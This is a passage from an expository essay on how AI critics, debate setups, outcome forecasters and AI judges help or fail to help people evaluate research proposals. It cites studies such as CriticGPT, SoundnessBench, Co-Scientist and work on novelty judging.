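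OpenAI's 2024 model CriticGPT reviewed computer code. To get training examples with known answers, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

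A programmer can often dismiss a false bug report by running the code, but dismissing a false objection to research can be much more expensive. If a critic objects that an effect will disappear in larger models, somebody may have to train a larger model to find out.

Later work has tested AI assistance in a setting closer to research, the peer review of conference papers. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews at the ICLR conference in 2025. An AI system privately suggested to reviewers how they could improve their reviews, such as by making a vague complaint specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. But the system commented on the reviews and didn't look for flaws in the papers.

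In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research proposals, much as OpenAI's contractors had planted bugs in code. They took 100 proposals that conference reviewers had considered sound and altered them so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. A rater could rely on GPT-5.4 to notice a mismatch that severe, but the paper reports that it remained insensitive to subtler flaws.

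### Two advocates and a judge

A single critic may be wrong, and the rater may not be able to tell. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards whichever system convinces the judge, and exposing the other's mistakes is one way to do that.

Chess shows why debate might help. To prove that a move wins, a single adviser would have to show the judge an answer to every reply, which is far too much to read. In a debate, the opponent picks the reply it considers strongest, the first debater answers it, and the judge follows a single line of play to the end. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could in theory settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains all NP problems, whose solutions are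 quick to check, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

Most experiments have used questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University used human debaters in 2023. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% with no help to 88% with a debate, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

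Some of that gain came from the judges seeing parts of the story, because the debaters could quote passages and a program verified the quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, programming and science questions without such a text, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer directly.

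A research proposal is more like the second group. In a debate about a story, the honest debater can quote the sentence that settles the question. No such sentence exists when the debate is about whether an untried drug will work. Both debaters can quote genuine papers and still be wrong about what the trial will show.

Long arguments are a further problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a proof with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the error. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A judge who rejects every argument like this will also reject long correct arguments, which a new theory may need.

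### Forecasting which idea will work

An outcome predictor doesn't argue with the rater at all. It learns from past experiments which ideas tend to succeed, then forecasts the result of a new one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built such a system for AI research. (Wen also led the 2024 study of raters whom RLHF had misled.)

Researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and recorded which method in each pair won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it an agent that searched for related papers published before June 2024. On 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than June 2024, the system picked the winner 77% of the time.

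Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description may slightly understate its performance, because the model saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the same method both times. A model that guessed separately each time would have scored 25%.

Twenty-five experts in language processing then made predictions on 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each pair and an average of nine minutes per prediction. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the human score to 60.0%.

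The sample is small. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. If the system and the experts made unrelated errors, chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in seven. The experts' poor result is still believable, because they hardly agreed with one another. An expert's prediction matched the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, compared with the 68.75% expected if all five had guessed at random.

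In the larger test, a system could do well merely by recognising which method was the authors' own, because each comparison comes from one paper's results and authors usually publish when their own method wins. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on whether the newer method had won. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. Recurring shortcuts included preferring complex methods and preferring specialised ones.

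The most relevant test used unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford study. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline (the standard method it was compared with). It was right on 21 of 33 ideas (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. If 21 of the new ideas lost to their baselines, always predicting that the baseline would win would have been just as accurate.

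Even 64% would be useful to a lab that can't test everything. If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the forecast picks the better of two ideas with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 64.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. If a lab used the forecast to choose the most promising of ten ideas to test, its choice would on average be 0.67 standard deviations better than a random one. A perfect forecaster's choice would be 1.54 standard deviations better, while the experts in this study would have done roughly no better than a random choice.

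But the system gives no reasons for its forecasts. Wen and colleagues also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning before predicting, and these scored only 48%. So a rater who disagrees with the accurate version can't find out what a forecast is based on, and has to either accept or ignore it.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat frontier models at this task. It proposes using the small models as reward models for AI agents, but hasn't yet measured how much doing so improves the ideas a research system produces.

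### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist combines several of these methods. According to Gu and colleagues, the system repeatedly generates, critiques and refines hypotheses. A scientist states a goal, and AI agents built on Google's Gemini models propose hypotheses, search the literature for problems with them and enter them in a tournament. Google described the system in a 2025 preprint, and the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

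In the tournament, a language model compares two hypotheses at a time. For the leading ones it simulates a debate between scientists before choosing a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, and after a comparison the rating of hypothesis A changes by

$$\Delta R_A=K\left(S-\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}\right)$$

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K at 32, a hypothesis that beats an equally rated rival gains 16 points, and one that beats a rival rated 400 points higher gains 29. Other agents then combine and rewrite the best hypotheses, and these enter the tournament in turn.

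The ratings rose as the system spent longer on a problem, but the judge was also an AI model, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the later hypotheses were better. On difficult science questions with known answers, Google found that higher-rated answers were correct more often, but researchers can't check the ratings this way on an open question without doing the research.

Researchers compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with laboratory results on three problems. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of those tested slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. It suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs acting on some of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. It also proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. A team at Imperial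 College London had already found this in experiments but hadn't yet published it.

These are real successes, though each is easier than it sounds. Many drugs slow cancer cells in a dish without helping patients, and some of those that Co-Scientist suggested were already cancer treatments. The Imperial team had published much of the groundwork for the bacterial result in 2023, and José Penadés, who led the work, has said the pieces were already in print. Penadés and Gary Peltz, whose lab ran the liver experiments, also co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper. To find out whether the tournament helps, researchers would have to test low-ranked hypotheses alongside high-ranked ones, without telling the people in the lab which were which.

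### Approving unsound proposals

The judge's accuracy limits how well a tournament like Google's can work. In their main experiment, Ho and colleagues examined whether language models can tell if a study's design could properly test its hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results, and used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as labels.

On average, twelve language models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. If half the proposals were sound, an approval would raise the chance that a proposal was sound only from 50% to 55%, while about 76% of rejected proposals would be unsound. A rater should therefore give more weight to a typical model's rejection than to its approval.

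Telling the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong made them stricter but not more discerning. They approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones, and the gap between the two approval rates fell from about 18 percentage points to 16. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at separating sound proposals from unsound ones, rejected every proposal. An agent that searched the literature did better than the models did with either prompt, but still approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

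The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some flaws may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher per proposal. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how often these researchers agreed with the reviewers:

| Judge (327 proposals) | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved |
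|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 35% | 84% |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 84% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 73% | 56% |
| Experts who saw only the proposal | 92% | 58% |

The experts rejected more of the unsound proposals than the strict models did and approved about twice as many of the sound ones. Much of what the reviewers objected to was therefore visible before the results were in. This finding is more encouraging for human raters than the one on forecasting benchmark scores, perhaps because spotting a bad experimental design is easier than guessing how a good experiment will turn out.

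### Questions that sound new to a model

AI judges don't seem well suited to assessing novelty either. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared research questions instead of full proposals, so that feasibility wouldn't matter. They used a language model to reconstruct the questions behind published computer science papers, then had other models read the earlier work that inspired those papers and write five questions of their own.

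Two experts and two AI judges compared 50 of the reconstructed questions with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions. The experts were not told which was which. The table shows which questions each judge considered less obvious.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's question | Paper authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
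| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The second expert's preference is weak enough to be chance, but the first expert's isn't. Neither resembles the AI judges' verdicts. The authors' questions had an advantage because they came from papers in the most-cited 10% of their fields, and an expert might have recognised some. This advantage could explain why the experts liked them, but not why the AI judges disliked them.

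The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were worded like research gaps but stayed close to one earlier paper. The AI judges could detect this when asked directly. Gemini rated how closely questions were tied to their source on a scale from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning closer ties. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while each model's best questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. A rater might therefore learn more by asking an AI judge a narrow question, such as whether an idea merely adjusts one known method, than by asking how novel the idea is.

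Gemini's verdicts were further from the experts' when it saw the questions side by side. When it scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question beat the authors' in 44.5% of cases. When it scored them together, this rose to 79.3%. Tournaments and citation judges like the one Tong and colleagues trained rely on such side-by-side comparisons.

### Agreeing with experts who disagree

Some comparisons look better for AI judges. Chen and colleagues tested 14 of them against the choices computer scientists made in Ideation Arena. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts' choices on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and most of the others did so 60–66% of the time. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60%. Writing good proposals and judging them seem to be different skills. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals that experts liked best, but its judgements matched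 theirs only 64.3% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked tenth as a writer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, but two experts agreed with each other only 56.8% of the time. If experts disagree because each departs at random from a shared consensus, a judge that always gave the consensus answer would match an individual expert about 68% of the time. By this standard, the best AI judge already predicts expert preferences about as well as any judge could, though the comparison is rough because the experts' agreement and the AI judge's performance were measured on different sets of proposals.

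*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports something similar for ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58%. *LigBench* (2026) also reports strong agreement between a language model and PhD-level researchers on 100 pairs of ideas. But Zhong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton in which AI judges did worse than experts at comparing AI safety proposals. Agreement also depends on whose judgement the AI is supposed to match. In a pilot by Gu and colleagues, two PhD students from the same lab rated 227 ideas, and their agreement with AI judges varied substantially.

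An AI judge that predicts expert opinion could replace much expensive human rating, but it wouldn't improve on the experts' judgement. A judge that perfectly matched the language experts' majority vote would have been right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs they tried to forecast.

### Checkable objections and long-term worth

The most useful AI assistance gives the rater something to check. An AI critic that finds a missing control group can point to the paragraph where it should be described. A search tool can show the rater an earlier paper that used the same method, or an old solution to the same problem, like those GPT-5 found for some of Erdős's problems.

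A rater today can't check an objection that nobody will care about a result in twenty years. The experiments on critique and debate all scored people against known answers, such as a planted bug or a sentence in a story. Outcome prediction uses results that arrive within months, but winning on three benchmarks doesn't show that the benchmarks measure anything important. Researchers haven't shown that any kind of AI help makes people better at picking the work that turns out to matter decades later.

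An AI that predicts only how likely an idea is to work could still help a lab choose which ideas to pursue. People would rate how much each idea would matter if it worked, and the lab would multiply that rating by the predicted chance of success. Suppose one idea has a 60% chance of working and would be worth 1 unit if it did, while a stranger idea has a 10% chance and would be worth 10. Their expected values are 0.6 and 1.0, so the lab should choose the stranger idea.

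This would require a predictor that gives trustworthy probabilities, whereas the system Wen and colleagues built only picks a winner from a pair. The lab would also depend on people's estimates of how much each idea is worth. If they value the stranger idea at 5 instead of 10, its expected value falls to 0.5 and the lab chooses the safer idea, even if both probabilities are correct.
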